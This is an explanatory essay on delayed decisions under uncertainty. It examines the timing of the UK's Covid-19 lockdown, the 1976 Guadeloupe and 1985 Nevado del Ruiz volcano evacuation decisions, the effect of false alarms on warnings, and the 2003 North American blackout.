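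### Slow to understand or slow to decide

How much of this was recognition delay depends on when those responsible understood that there might be an emergency. The table shows the recognition delay for three possible dates, counted from SAGE's first meeting.

| Date taken as the moment of understanding | Recognition delay | Decision delay to the requests of 16 March | Decision delay to the order of 23 March |
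|---|---|---|---|
| 30 January, the WHO declares an emergency | 8 days | 46 days | 53 days |
| 3 March, the governments publish their plan | 41 days | 13 days | 20 days |
| 13 March, SAGE revises its view of the epidemic | 51 days | 3 days | 10 days |

Much of the evidence from ministers and officials points to the last row. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* partly supports their account. With few tests and poor surveillance, decision-makers did not realise how far the virus was spreading undetected. The Department of Health and Social Care had also given misleading assurances that the country was well prepared.

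In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's hearing transcript, *13 December 2023* (2023), lawyers for bereaved families reject the claims that the government was taken by surprise in early March and that it would have prepared at once had it recognised the danger sooner. On their account, most of the two months was decision delay. Ministers and officials, like witnesses after any disaster, had an interest in how the delay was explained.

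Both sides can be right, because the governments had more than one decision to make. More tests, better surveillance and a written plan for restrictions would have cost very little compared with half a million deaths, so even a small probability of an epidemic justified them. The evidence for those steps was sufficient by early February, and the delay in taking them during the rest of the month was decision delay. A lockdown needs much stronger evidence because it costs so much more. Few people in Britain were calling for one in February, and until about 13 March the main obstacle was that ministers and their advisers did not know how close the danger was. More testing would have shown them, so neglecting the cheaper steps prolonged their ignorance.

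### What a week costs when infections double

When an epidemic spreads freely, each infected person infects several others, who do the same, so infections double at a steady interval. If that interval is d days, infections after t days are 2^(t/d) times the starting number. In a week, infections multiply by five if they double every three days, by four if they double every three and a half days, and by 3.4 if they double every four days.

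SAGE thought the epidemic was growing more slowly than it was. Its scientists put the doubling time at about five or six days, according to the blog julesandjames (2023), a persistent critic of SAGE's modelling. An error of a few days in the doubling time compounds, so estimated cases fall further behind actual cases over time.

| Doubling time | Growth in one week | Growth in four weeks | Days to grow a hundredfold |
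|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 5.0 times | 645 times | 20 |
| 3.5 days | 4.0 times | 256 times | 23 |
| 4 days | 3.4 times | 128 times | 27 |
| 5 days | 2.6 times | 49 times | 33 |
| 6 days | 2.2 times | 25 times | 40 |

If hospitals can cope until infections have grown a hundredfold, someone who thinks infections double every five or six days expects to have 33 to 40 days to act. If infections actually double every three and a half days, there are only 23 days, so a plan to act in the fourth week would seem prudent but be too late.

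Late data make this worse. When infections double every three and a half days, the true number is 2.7 times the reported figure if the data are five days old, and four times if they are a week old. Such delays alone could explain much of the underestimate of the epidemic that SAGE recognised on 13 March.

The small early numbers were also falsely reassuring. In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *22 November 2023* (2023), the transcript of his evidence, Whitty recalls that people could not grasp how quickly 590 reported cases and 10 deaths would become very large numbers. If nothing had changed, 590 cases would have grown to about 151,000 in four weeks if they doubled every three and a half days, or about 29,000 if they doubled every five days. The larger figure would probably have alarmed any minister who saw it, while the smaller one might have seemed manageable.

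### The reasons for waiting

Ministers and advisers had four main reasons to delay. None was foolish, and Hallett acknowledges there was often "no right answer or good outcome".

The most obvious reason to delay was the cost. In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Transcript of Module 2 Public Hearing on 3 October 2023* (2023), the Inquiry's counsel says the lockdowns caused mental illness, lost schooling, untreated disease, wider inequality and huge public debts. He adds that the economy shrank by 10 per cent in 2020, though some of that would have happened without a lockdown, because frightened people stay away from shops anyway. Hallett, the Inquiry's chair, accepts that the harm was severe but objects that the governments never weighed it properly. She says they did not look hard enough at what closing schools would do to children, and went into lockdown without a plan for getting out.

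The high cost of a lockdown is also a reason to wait only if there is a fair chance that it will prove unnecessary. Otherwise, a later start lets infections grow, so the lockdown must last longer to bring them down. For example, if infections quadruple during a week's delay and then halve every two weeks under lockdown, the delay adds four weeks of restrictions, because infections must halve twice to return to their earlier level. Even a minister who worried only about the economy would therefore want to start early if he was sure that a lockdown was unavoidable.

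Another reason for the delay was the fear of "behavioural fatigue", the idea that people will obey restrictions only for so long. On this view, a government should save restrictions for the weeks when they do most good. Whitty said at a press conference on 9 March that if the government went too early, people would get tired and it would be hard to sustain the measures through the peak.

The origin of the advice about behavioural fatigue is hard to trace. SAGE had a group of behavioural scientists, SPI-B, but the Cabinet Office and the prime minister's office also had behavioural teams. Hallett found that this arrangement was sometimes fragmented and left nobody accountable for advice, and she gave behavioural fatigue as her example. Members of SPI-B denied that the idea was theirs. On 16 March, more than 600 behavioural scientists signed an open letter asking the government to publish its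 evidence, and to reconsider if it had none.

Events did not bear out the fear that people would tire of restrictions. Hallett judged that the "Stay at Home" message was effective at maximising compliance in the first lockdown, to the point of discouraging people from seeking medical help when they needed it. This is good evidence about the spring, but it cannot show that people would have complied as readily a fortnight earlier, with ten reported deaths instead of more than three hundred. The argument for delay is also flawed because, if people's patience is limited, a government should want restrictions to be as short as possible, which means starting while infections are low. Fatigue is a reason for delay only if restrictions must last a fixed time whenever they begin.

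Some advisers were trying to time the peak. They expected most people to catch the virus eventually and doubted that any country could suppress it for long. They thought very strict early measures would leave the population without immunity, so infections would surge again when the measures ended, perhaps in winter when hospitals are busiest. They preferred to slow the epidemic and flatten its peak to a level hospitals could cope with. SAGE's minutes of 13 March record that its members unanimously expected complete suppression to cause a second peak. The BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* reports Hallett's finding that in the early days government scientists advised holding back restrictions until the virus was nearer its peak, to help build up immunity. Dominic Cummings, then Johnson's chief adviser, says the experts advised doing "almost nothing".

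SAGE was right that a second wave would come, but the strategy failed because hospitals could not have coped with even the flattened peak. In a paper released on 16 March, Ferguson's team projected that the best mix of measures short of suppression would still lead to about 250,000 deaths in Great Britain and demand for intensive care at eight times what hospitals could supply. Delaying infections was also more valuable than the advisers recognised, since each month gave doctors time to find better treatments and researchers time to develop a vaccine. The UK began vaccinating in December 2020. Nobody could have been sure of that in March, but the chance of a vaccine was a reason to delay infections for longer.

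The last reason for delay, doubtful data, is in principle the best of the four. As with the inspection of the dam, waiting makes sense when better information will arrive before the harm does. In March 2020 information was arriving late, and from 12 March there was less of it. The BBC reports the Inquiry's view that containment had failed by that date and that, because the scientists did not know how widely the virus was spreading, they did not advise abandoning it. Whitty also did not want the UK to be the first country to give up on containment, and preferred to wait until the WHO had accepted that there was a pandemic, which it did on 11 March. The Inquiry judged this "the wrong approach". The WHO's declaration contained no information about infections in Britain, so it could not have shown Whitty how widely the virus was spreading there.

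### The estimate of 23,000 deaths

Hallett reports that a lockdown one week earlier would have reduced deaths in England up to 1 July 2020 by 48 per cent, or about 23,000. Dunton (2025), in *Covid Inquiry*, specifies that this earlier lockdown would have been mandatory and imposed on or immediately after 16 March.

These two numbers imply about 48,000 deaths in the first wave. If infections had been quadrupling every week until the lockdown, starting it a week earlier would have left a quarter as many infections on the day it began. Infections would then have declined in the same way, so about a quarter as many people would have died. The earlier lockdown would have prevented 75 per cent of the deaths, or some 36,000, which is much higher than the estimate.

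The calculation already counts the people who had caught the virus by 16 March and would have died anyway, so they do not explain the gap. If infections quadrupled every week, only a quarter of the people infected by 23 March had caught the virus by 16 March.

The main explanation is probably that infections rose less than fourfold in the week before lockdown. On 16 March Johnson asked people to keep apart, which many had already begun to do, and schools, pubs and restaurants closed on 20 March. Locking down a week earlier would therefore have replaced a week in which growth was already slowing. A 48 per cent reduction in deaths would be expected if infections rose about 1.9 times over that week, doubling in a little over seven days. A stay-at-home order could also do less to prevent some deaths, such as those in care homes and hospitals where the virus was already spreading.

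The estimate of 23,000 deaths covers only part of the delay, the seven days after 16 March. If the government understood the danger on 13 March, an order on 16 March would still have come three days later. No comparable estimate exists for the deaths that better decisions in February would have prevented. The time lost before 13 March may well have mattered more, since infections were then growing at their full rate.

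### Objections to the estimate

GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* reports that Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, two Oxford academics who have long criticised lockdowns, say the Inquiry presented speculative modelling as settled fact. The modelling came from Ferguson's team, which had also pressed the government to act, so it was not independent of the argument it now supports.

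In her statement, Hallett says that the failure to lock down earlier "may have cost lives" and that the evidence suggests deaths would have been 48 per cent lower. The Inquiry's summary uses less cautious wording, that modelling shows there would have been about 23,000 fewer deaths. In its 2021 paper, the Imperial team estimated 25,600 deaths with an earlier lockdown, with a plausible range of 15,900 to 38,400. The reduction could therefore have been as small as 10,000 or as large as 33,000. Even 10,000 is a great many deaths, but "about 23,000" suggests more precision than the model has.

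The statistician Simon Wood also questioned the lockdown's effect. He worked backwards from daily deaths and argued in 2021 that fatal infections had probably started to fall before 23 March. If so, the requests of 16 March and people's own caution already had infections falling, and the legal order did less than the Imperial team believed. That team concluded that only the lockdown consistently brought R, the average number of people whom one infected person infects, below one. The dispute matters more for whether the country needed a legal order than for how much harm the delay did, because on Wood's account the government would still have saved many lives by making the requests of 16 March a week earlier.

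The estimate also stops at 1 July, so it does not account for people whom an earlier lockdown would have saved in April but who might have died in the winter wave. The BBC notes that the report does not claim that the total UK toll of 227,000 would have been lower, since that also depended on later events. Pagel, in *the uk covid inquiry has laid bare*, goes further and reads the findings as showing that governments could have prevented tens of thousands of deaths across the first two waves. That reading rests on the model for the first wave and on the Inquiry's judgement about the effect of earlier autumn restrictions for the second.

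Nicola Sturgeon, then first minister of Scotland, raised the problem of hindsight. She said mistakes were inevitable in a crisis so uncertain, and that she had acted on the best advice available. The Inquiry began knowing how many people had died, which leaves it open to outcome bias. Hallett replies in part that she took account of the pressure and the missing data. A better reply is that several of her findings do not depend on how things turned out. The governments knew in February that their worst case was catastrophic and their testing system was inadequate, and they could have drawn up lockdown plans without knowing whether they would need them.

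The case for criticising ministers over the week of 16 to 23 March is less clear. They had learned on 13 March that the epidemic was well ahead of their estimates, and three days later they brought in restrictions that would have been unthinkable a month before. It was reasonable to hope these would be enough, but ministers did not have time to wait and find out.

### Milder steps, taken earlier

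Hallett thinks that if the governments had introduced the restrictions of 16 March sooner, while there were fewer cases, the lockdown might have been shorter or, "conceivably", unnecessary. At the very least, she says, there would have been time to see whether the restrictions were working.

If the number of infections quadrupled in the week after 9 March and then grew 1.9 times in the week after Johnson's requests of 16 March, it was 7.7 times its 9 March level on 23 March. If Johnson had made the same requests on 9 March, and they had slowed the epidemic equally, infections would have reached 3.7 times that level by 23 March, less than half as many. They would not have reached 7.7 times that level until about 31 March, 22 days after the requests began.

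Those 22 days matter because restrictions take time to show an effect. People who need a hospital bed usually arrive about twelve days after they catch the virus. When ministers ordered the lockdown, the requests of 16 March were seven days old, so hospital admissions gave almost no evidence of whether they had worked. Acting early would have given ministers three weeks, and with them some of the information they had been waiting for. If admissions were levelling off, they could have held back the legal order, and if not, they would have imposed it at the same level of infection as they actually did.

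Nobody knows how likely it is that the milder steps would have been enough. In the calculation above they only slow the epidemic, and a lockdown still follows. Wood's interpretation of the deaths makes it more plausible that they could have stopped it. Hallett gives no probability or model for her finding that they could "conceivably" have been enough, but that wording seems about right. The more modest claim, that the lockdown might have been shorter, is easier to accept because it would have started with fewer infections.

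### The same choice in the autumn

The UK and Welsh governments delayed again in autumn 2020, when they had far more testing and a better understanding of the virus. This suggests that poor data were not the main cause of the delay in March. SAGE listed a short "circuit breaker" lockdown among its options on 21 September. The UK government chose weaker measures for England, and the second national lockdown there began on 5 November, 45 days later. The Inquiry found that a circuit breaker in late September or early October might have shortened that lockdown or avoided it entirely. In Wales, ministers received advice on 5 October that they needed further restrictions, and their two-week "firebreak" began on 23 October.

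The delays in autumn 2020 came mostly from slow decisions rather than slow recognition of the threat. The governments knew that a second wave was likely and could watch it growing, and Hallett called the repetition of the spring's failings "inexcusable". The autumn delays make it harder to believe that reluctance to act played no part in March. Scotland did better by imposing strict local measures quickly, and avoided a nationwide lockdown that autumn. It had also lifted its earlier restrictions more gradually than England, so quick decisions may explain only part of its success.

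Hallett made 19 recommendations, on subjects including the running of SAGE, the structures for making decisions in an emergency, and scrutiny by Parliament. The UK Government (2026) published its response on 25 March 2026. The recommendations do not include a pre-set trigger, such as a level of hospital admissions at which restrictions would begin. Ferguson had raised the idea in "Timing and triggering of non-pharmaceutical interventions", a paper he sent to the prime minister's office on 10 March 2020. Such a trigger would have to be set very low, because hospital admissions reflect infections from about twelve days earlier, and infections that double every three and a half days grow almost elevenfold in that time.

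## Two volcano evacuation decisions, Guadeloupe 1976 and Nevado del Ruiz 1985

In 1976 French officials evacuated the towns around La Soufrière, a volcano on the Caribbean island of Guadeloupe, for about four months, and no major eruption came. In 1985 Colombian officials did not evacuate Armero, a town below the volcano Nevado del Ruiz, and a mudflow killed most of its people. The early warnings were similar at both volcanoes, where earthquakes had continued for months and steam had blasted ash from the summit. Such activity can lead to a large eruption or end after a small one.

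Steam explosions happen when heat from below boils groundwater, and they mostly throw out old rock. A magmatic eruption brings fresh molten rock, or magma, to the surface and can send clouds of hot gas and ash down the mountain faster than anyone can run. Officials in Guadeloupe had grown up hearing how such a cloud from Mount Pelée, on the nearby island of Martinique, killed almost everyone in the town of Saint-Pierre in 1902.

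### La Soufrière: 73,600 people moved

The observatory on La Soufrière normally recorded about 15 earthquakes a month. In March 1976 it recorded 607 (Hincks, Komorowski and colleagues, 2014, *Retrospective analysis of uncertain eruption precursors at La Soufrière volcano, Guadeloupe, 1975–77*). The observatory's head, Michel Feuillard, had warned the prefect, the French state's chief official on the island, in November 1975, and the prefect had asked for an evacuation plan the same day. On 8 July 1976 the volcano exploded without immediate warning and darkened the sky for 20 minutes. About 25,000 people fled without an order. Two days later the prefect asked everyone to return to normal life, and nearly all who had fled were back by 22 July.

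On 12 August scientists reported that 40 per cent of the latest ash was fresh glass, which forms when magma cools quickly, so magma seemed to be close to the surface. Officials cleared the nearest villages that day and moved the sick and elderly the next day. On 15 August Feuillard and two visiting experts, Robert Brousse from Paris and John Tomblin from Trinidad, told officials that the process was irreversible and that everyone had to leave the danger area. The prefect gave the order at 8.40 in the morning, and the last 40,000 people had left by nine that evening, with no injuries. About 2,000 refused to go.

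The volcanic glass that had been mistaken for a sign of new magma came from pumice left by an eruption in about 1530. La Soufrière exploded 26 times between July 1976 and March 1977 without bringing up new magma, and nobody died. Hincks and colleagues estimated that the evacuation cost about $342 million in the money of the time, or about $4,600 per evacuee.

Guadeloupe's prefect took under four months to recognise the threat, counting from the first swarm of earthquakes in July 1975 to his request for a plan. He then took another nine months to decide to evacuate. Most of that wait was sensible, because Hincks and colleagues estimate that the chance of a magmatic eruption within three months was almost certainly below 1 per cent until July 1976. He decided three days after receiving the report of fresh volcanic glass, and the final stage of the evacuation took about twelve hours.

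Ending the evacuation took far longer. The prefect knew by 20 September that the ash contained no fresh glass, but he did not end the evacuation until 15 December. In the meantime he let people return to some areas for daytime work and to others permanently. After August, keeping people away was the default, the reverse of the usual situation, and an official who sent them home would be responsible if the volcano then killed them.

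### The scientists' quarrel

French people mostly remember the crisis as a fight between Haroun Tazieff, whose films had made volcanoes popular, and the geochemist Claude Allègre. The Independent's *Obituary* of Tazieff says that he opposed the "needless" evacuation in an argument with Allègre, "correctly, as it turned out". Neither man took part in the 15 August decision to evacuate. Tazieff, who ran the volcano observatories of a Paris research institute, had reassured the prefect on 26 July and left for Ecuador. Allègre, the institute's new director, reached the island on 28 August, when the argument was about whether people could go home.

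Tazieff held that no magma was rising, and that if it did rise, there would be warning signs before any catastrophe. His second claim mattered more for the evacuation, because a prefect who could count on warning signs could safely wait for them. There was evidence against it. The explosion of 8 July had come without warning, and many scientists thought that the worst blast would come at the start of an eruption, as they believed it had at Mount Pelée. In 1979 another Caribbean volcano, the Soufrière of St Vincent, erupted after only faint tremors in the last twelve hours. In Guadeloupe the last 40,000 people alone needed about twelve hours to leave.

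The estimates of the danger were far apart.

| Who | When | Chance of a dangerous eruption |
|---|---|---|
| Tazieff | July 1976 | "Extremely low" for a cloud like Mount Pelée's |
| Tomblin | 10 August | 25 per cent that magma was present, and 50 per cent that it would then cause a large eruption, or 12.5 per cent overall |
| The prefect | 16 August | Only 1 chance in 10,000 that nothing would happen |
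| Allègre and a colleague | 15 September | Major events likely within weeks or months |
| Seven volcanologists, looking back in 2007 | As of 31 August 1976 | About 40 per cent within three months |

Tomblin's estimate was the most useful to officials because it separated what he doubted from what would happen if he was wrong. The prefect, who had to explain the order to the public, gave the least defensible estimate.

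The estimate in the last row comes from Hincks and colleagues, who asked seven volcanologists, including themselves, how likely each kind of evidence would be if magma were rising and if it were not. They entered the answers and the observations available in 1976 into a Bayesian belief network, a diagram of linked probabilities. Given the evidence on 31 August, the most likely outcome was no eruption, at 50 per cent. They concluded that the evacuation was rational and that the scientists on either side who sounded certain had no basis for their certainty.

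That verdict deserves a little caution because the network counted the report of fresh glass as evidence, as anyone would have in August 1976, and the estimate peaked when that evidence was strongest. Hincks and colleagues accept that some of their probabilities may be too high. The seven experts also disagreed widely. Their combined answers on how often magma stirs under La Soufrière ranged from about once in 3,300 years to three times a year.

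An international committee met in November 1976, approved the August evacuation and recommended that people return. *The 1975–1977 crisis of la Soufrière de Guadeloupe (F.W.I.)* (Feuillard, Allègre and colleagues, 1983) later described the episode as a "still-born" magmatic eruption, in which magma moved but never reached the surface. Most specialists now accept this explanation. If it is right, the danger that prompted the evacuation was real, even though the magmatic eruption never came.

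Komorowski, Hincks and colleagues (2015), in *Improving crisis decision-making at times of uncertain volcanic unrest (Guadeloupe, 1976)*, report that some islanders still regard the evacuation as unnecessary and think that officials exaggerated the risk for political reasons. The evacuation reinforced an existing policy of moving the banana port from the evacuated capital, Basse-Terre, to Pointe-à-Pitre, which helped to ruin the capital's economy. The experts' public quarrel also left a lasting distrust of science.

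### Nevado del Ruiz: a map and no order

Nevado del Ruiz has an ice cap, so even a small eruption can be deadly. Hot debris melts snow and ice, and the meltwater picks up mud and boulders as it flows down the valleys, forming a mudflow called a lahar. A lahar in 1845 killed about 1,000 people in the Lagunilla river valley, according to Scientific American's *November 13, 1985*. The town of Armero was later built on the same ground, where the river leaves the mountains.

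Unrest began at Nevado del Ruiz in November 1984, but seismographs were not in place until the following spring and summer, according to the National Research Council's *The Eruption of Nevado Del Ruiz Volcano Colombia, South America* (1991). On 11 September 1985 a steam explosion sent a small mudflow down one valley. On 7 October, 37 days before the eruption, government geologists presented a hazard map that showed Armero in the path of mudflows.

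Ash began to fall on Armero on the afternoon of 13 November. A resident quoted in PreventionWeb's *A lesson in vulnerability* went to church for advice, and the priest told her to enjoy a beautiful show that she would never see again. Regional officials met and discussed an evacuation, but no effective order reached the town. The volcano erupted at about nine in the evening and melted roughly a tenth of its ice. The lahars moved at about 30 kilometres an hour, according to EARTH Magazine's *Nevado del Ruiz eruption triggers deadly lahars*, and reached Armero around half past eleven. They killed about 23,000 people there and in other towns.

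The geologist Barry Voight reconstructed the year before the disaster in *The 1985 Nevado del Ruiz volcano catastrophe* (1990). He concluded that the government had on the whole acted responsibly, but had been unwilling to accept the economic and political damage of an early evacuation or a false alarm. Scientists had foreseen the hazard correctly but could not promise a reliable last-minute warning, so officials who would act only on such a warning were taking a calculated risk of catastrophe.

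Voight also describes a period of about ten months, ending with the September explosion, in which institutions did not believe the volcano was dangerous. Officials then delayed the evacuation decision for nine weeks, and the mudflow came before they gave an order.

Waiting for the eruption before evacuating Armero made some sense, because higher ground lay within walking distance and the mudflow took more than two hours to arrive. If residents had been warned at nine o'clock, the town could have been empty by eleven. But the plan needed someone to see the eruption at night, understand it, get through to Armero and persuade people to leave their homes in heavy rain. In the dam example, waiting is low-risk only if s, the chance that the disaster arrives before the town is clear, is small. At Armero, s depended on a chain of telephones and radios that officials had never properly tested, and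 that night it failed. A siren and a rehearsed route would have cut the execution time and removed much of the case for evacuating early.

### Judging a decision by its result

Someone who knows only the outcomes would judge the Guadeloupe evacuation foolish and the failure to evacuate around Ruiz negligent. Judging a decision by its result is called outcome bias, and Jonathan Baron and John Hershey published the standard experiments on it in 1988. They gave students descriptions of other people's medical decisions and gambles, along with the results, and made clear that the students had all the relevant information the decision-maker had had. In one story, a surgeon operates on a man with a heart condition, knowing that a small share of patients die from the operation. Students rated the surgeon's decision more highly when the patient lived than when he died. The students who were asked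 whether results should affect such judgements said they should not, but the results still affected theirs.

Guadeloupe in 1976 shows how much an official's reputation can depend on luck. The prefect sent people home after the explosion of 8 July and left most of them there for 38 days, about as long as Colombian officials had between the hazard map and the eruption. Hincks and colleagues put the chance of a magmatic eruption within three months at around 30 per cent for that period. If the volcano had erupted on 1 August, an inquiry would have found that the prefect had a plan on file and a warning from the observatory but told frightened families to go back, and he would now be remembered alongside the officials at Ruiz.

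Outcomes are some evidence about which forecast was right, but less than people think. Suppose an islander thought Tomblin's 12.5 per cent chance of an eruption and the later panel's 40 per cent were equally likely to be correct. If no eruption follows, she should favour Tomblin's figure by about 59 to 41, because that outcome had an 87.5 per cent chance on his figure and 60 per cent on the panel's. This small shift doesn't support claims that the danger was negligible or certain.

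Even without considering the outcomes, the officials at Ruiz are harder to excuse than those in Guadeloupe. By October 1985, they had access to a hazard map that included the town of Armero and local accounts of an earlier mudflow on the same ground, and there was a refuge nearby.

The choice of cases also distorts the picture. Guadeloupe is famous because a costly evacuation proved unnecessary, and Ruiz because a delay ended in mass death. Delays that ended well are missing here, as they were from the court cases over L'Aquila and Valencia. La Soufrière had steam eruptions in 1690, 1797, 1812, 1836 and 1956 that never became magmatic, and few people outside the island have heard of them. A student who learned about volcanic crises only from disasters would conclude that waiting is always fatal. Colombian officials who looked at these five eruptions might have felt encouraged to wait.

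### Whether false alarms make people ignore the next warning

Roulston and Smith had to assume how quickly false alarms make people stop listening to warnings. Other researchers have tried to measure this and reached different conclusions. Most of them studied American tornado warnings, about three quarters of which are false alarms.

Simmons and Sutter (2009, *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*) compared US tornadoes from 1986 onwards, allowing for their strength and frequency and for how early the warning came. Where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, a typical gap between places, tornadoes killed 12 to 29 per cent more people and injured 14 to 32 per cent more. Simmons and Sutter thought this effect was about as large as that of longer warning times, so forecasters could not save lives simply by issuing more warnings. US forecasters have since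 raised their threshold for warnings and now miss more tornadoes as a result, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*.

Deaths are only indirect evidence of what people did when they heard a warning. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, asked people directly in four surveys of 4,162 residents of the south-eastern United States. Respondents guessed that 39 per cent of local warnings were false, but the average for their counties was about 87 per cent, and their guesses were unrelated to the local record. The real share of false alarms did not predict whether they reported taking shelter or other protective action. Those who believed false alarms were frequent were slightly more likely to report doing so. After a false alarm, 58 per cent said they would be more likely to heed the next warning, although 38 per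 cent said they would second-guess it.

These answers describe what people remember or expect, so they may make people seem more likely to act than they are. The null result is still fairly informative, because the published figures suggest that the surveys could have missed a fall of up to about 8 per cent in the odds of acting for each standard deviation of extra false alarms, but probably not much more. If 60 per cent of people normally take shelter, a fall of that size would reduce the share to 58 per cent and expose about 5 per cent more people. That is much less than the rise in deaths that Simmons and Sutter found. Either people report their behaviour inaccurately, or places with many false alarms differ in some other way that makes tornadoes deadlier.

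Earlier surveys do not settle whether false alarms make people less likely to act on warnings. Lim and colleagues report that Trainor and colleagues (2015) questioned 804 Americans and found that those in counties with more false alarms were less likely to act, even though they did not know how high their county's rate was. It is hard to see how a rate they do not know could put people off, unless they learn to ignore warnings from neighbours or local officials.

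An experiment avoids some of these problems because the researcher controls the warnings. In LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, 354 participants used a temperature forecast and a computer's advice to decide each night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost money, and an untreated freeze brought a large penalty. More false alarms made people moderately less willing to follow the advice, but slightly reducing false alarms made no clear difference. People made better decisions when the forecast also gave the probability of freezing. Lim and colleagues overstate the result when they list this experiment among the evidence against a false-alarm effect.

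Sawada, Kanai and Kotani (2022) simulated a town whose trust in flood warnings rises and falls with the warnings' recent success. False alarms reduced preparation and increased damage, largely because of how they set up the model. Victoria University of Wellington's *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems* (2026) describes a more practical difficulty. In one recent storm a buoy measured a wave of about ten metres, but the damage at any spot on the coast also depended on the tide and the shape of the shore. An accurate storm forecast can therefore seem wrong to people on most of the streets it covered.

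People can largely stop responding when the same alarm fails repeatedly. The town of Carnation, in Washington state, lies below a dam, and faulty sirens have sounded there several times. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes how the mayor drove to the evacuation site each time and found that nobody else was coming. People learn something different from an accidental siren than from an official who explains a 10 per cent chance of an event that then does not happen. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) recommends that agencies be open about false alarms to keep people's trust.

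None of these studies covers an absence from home close to the four months in Guadeloupe. Sheltering from a tornado takes minutes, so the bitterness in Guadeloupe may reflect a hardship that tornado surveys cannot capture. The evidence so far on the effect of false alarms supports explaining them well and making protective action less burdensome, but it gives only a weak reason to withhold a warning when thousands of lives are at stake.

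### Evacuating at a set probability

Volcanologists have since tried to replace arguments like the one in Guadeloupe with a threshold set beforehand. Marzocchi and Woo (2007) note in *Probabilistic eruption forecasting and the call for an evacuation* that officials usually decide to evacuate subjectively and in small groups. They proposed combining a running estimate of the chance of an eruption with the cost-loss rule.

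Woo (2008), in *Probabilistic criteria for volcano evacuation decisions*, expressed the benefit of moving people through the share of evacuees who would owe their lives to it if the volcano erupted. Call that share E, the cost per evacuee c, and the amount a society will spend to save one life V. Evacuation is then worth its cost when the probability of an eruption is above

c/(E × V)

Guadeloupe's evacuation cost about $4,600 per person. If, for illustration, a life was valued at $1 million in 1976, the probability of an eruption needed to justify that cost depends on how many of those who stayed would have died. If an eruption would have killed one in ten of them, the threshold is 4.6 per cent, and Tomblin's estimate of 12.5 per cent is well above it. If it would have killed one in a hundred, the threshold is 46 per cent, and even the later panel's 40 per cent falls short. At Tomblin's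 probability, evacuating breaks even if an eruption would have killed about 3.7 per cent. The scientists argued mostly about whether magma was present, but the case for evacuating depended at least as much on how many people an eruption would reach.

By the same formula, the Colombian government's decision is much harder to defend. The mudflow killed roughly two thirds of Armero's people, so E is about two thirds. Even at Guadeloupe's cost per person, that gives a threshold of about 0.7 per cent. Evacuation would have cost less in Colombia, a much poorer country, but its government could perhaps also have spent less to save a life. This value of E comes from hindsight, but the map had shown the town in the path of the mud, and officials could have guessed that few would survive it.

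A threshold also needs to allow for the time an evacuation takes. *Principles of volcanic risk metrics* (Marzocchi and Woo, 2009) examines Vesuvius and Campi Flegrei, the volcanic areas on either side of Naples. Italy plans to move about half a million people from around Campi Flegrei over three days. If clear signs appeared only twelve hours before an eruption, as on St Vincent in 1979, officials would have to act while the probability of an eruption was still low and scientists still disagreed.

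Cost-benefit thresholds are also hard to apply when the location of an eruption is uncertain, as a recent test on Auckland, New Zealand, showed. The city stands on a field of small volcanoes, where the next eruption may occur almost anywhere. *Cost-benefit analysis for evacuation decision-support* (2023) combined a cost-benefit threshold with a forecast that updates as unrest develops, and compared the resulting evacuation zones with those in the city's existing plan. One threshold it used was a 0.826 per cent chance of death. If an eruption were certain but equally likely to strike any one of 200 neighbourhoods, each would face a risk of 0.5 per cent, and the rule would evacuate nobody, although somebody would be sure to die. In such a place, officials may have to use a rougher rule, such as evacuating everyone within five kilometres of the likely area, and accept that most of those who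 leave would have been safe at home.

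## Power cuts that save a grid and the 2003 North American blackout

Volcanologists have proposed evacuating when the probability of an eruption reaches a level fixed in advance, and electricity grid companies have long had something similar for power cuts. When a grid is close to failing, its operators can deliberately disconnect some customers to keep the power on for the rest, which engineers call load shedding. On 14 August 2003, nobody ordered load shedding in northern Ohio, and a blackout spread across an area of the United States and Canada with about 50 million people.

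### Why cutting off some customers can save the rest

Grids store very little electricity, so power stations must generate it at the moment people use it. All the generators on a grid turn in step, producing current that in North America alternates at 60 cycles a second, or 60 hertz. If customers draw more power than the stations supply, the frequency falls. Low frequency can damage turbines, so generators disconnect, which makes the shortage worse.

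Overloaded power lines can fail in a similar chain. A line that carries too much power heats up, stretches and sags, and may touch a tree. Protective switches then disconnect, or "trip", the line, and its power moves at once to the remaining lines, which heat up in turn. Either process can become a cascade, which spreads too fast for people to stop. Cutting demand early enough prevents a cascade, so operators have to order the cuts before the blackout begins.

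Grid operators are supposed to run the network with enough margin to survive losing any single line or power station. Under the industry's rules in 2003, they had 30 minutes to restore that margin after such a loss.

According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), disconnecting 1,500 megawatts (MW) around Cleveland and Akron could have averted a blackout of 61,800 MW. If the cut and the blackout had lasted equally long, the action threshold, meaning the probability of a blackout above which the cut was worth making, would have been 1,500/61,800, or about 2.4 per cent. It was actually lower, because some places went without power for four days and the cut might have lasted only an evening. The blackout cost the United States between $4 billion and $10 billion.

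### The afternoon in Ohio

The power company FirstEnergy ran the grid around Cleveland and Akron from a control room in Ohio. It shared some lines with a neighbouring company, American Electric Power (AEP). Two regional coordinators oversaw the companies, MISO for FirstEnergy and PJM for AEP.

| Time | What happened | What FirstEnergy's control room knew |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | The alarm software stops working | Operators go on trusting it |
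| 14:27 | The Star–South Canton line touches a tree, trips and reconnects | AEP rings at 14:32, but the operators have no alarm |
| 15:05 | The Harding–Chamberlin line touches a tree and stays off | Nothing |
| 15:32 | The Hanna–Juniper line does the same | Nothing |
| 15:35 | Power station staff start ringing about voltage spikes | One operator thinks it is "somebody else's problem" |
| 15:41 | Star–South Canton trips for good | AEP tells them at 15:45 |
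| 15:42 | | An operator tells the computer staff that nothing is updating |
| 15:45 | | The shift supervisor tells his manager they seem to be losing the system |
| 15:56 | PJM warns that the Sammis–Star line is overloaded | They cannot confirm it and suspect that AEP has lost lines |
| 16:05:57 | Sammis–Star trips, and the cascade can no longer be stopped | |
| By 16:12 | Most of the affected area is dark | |

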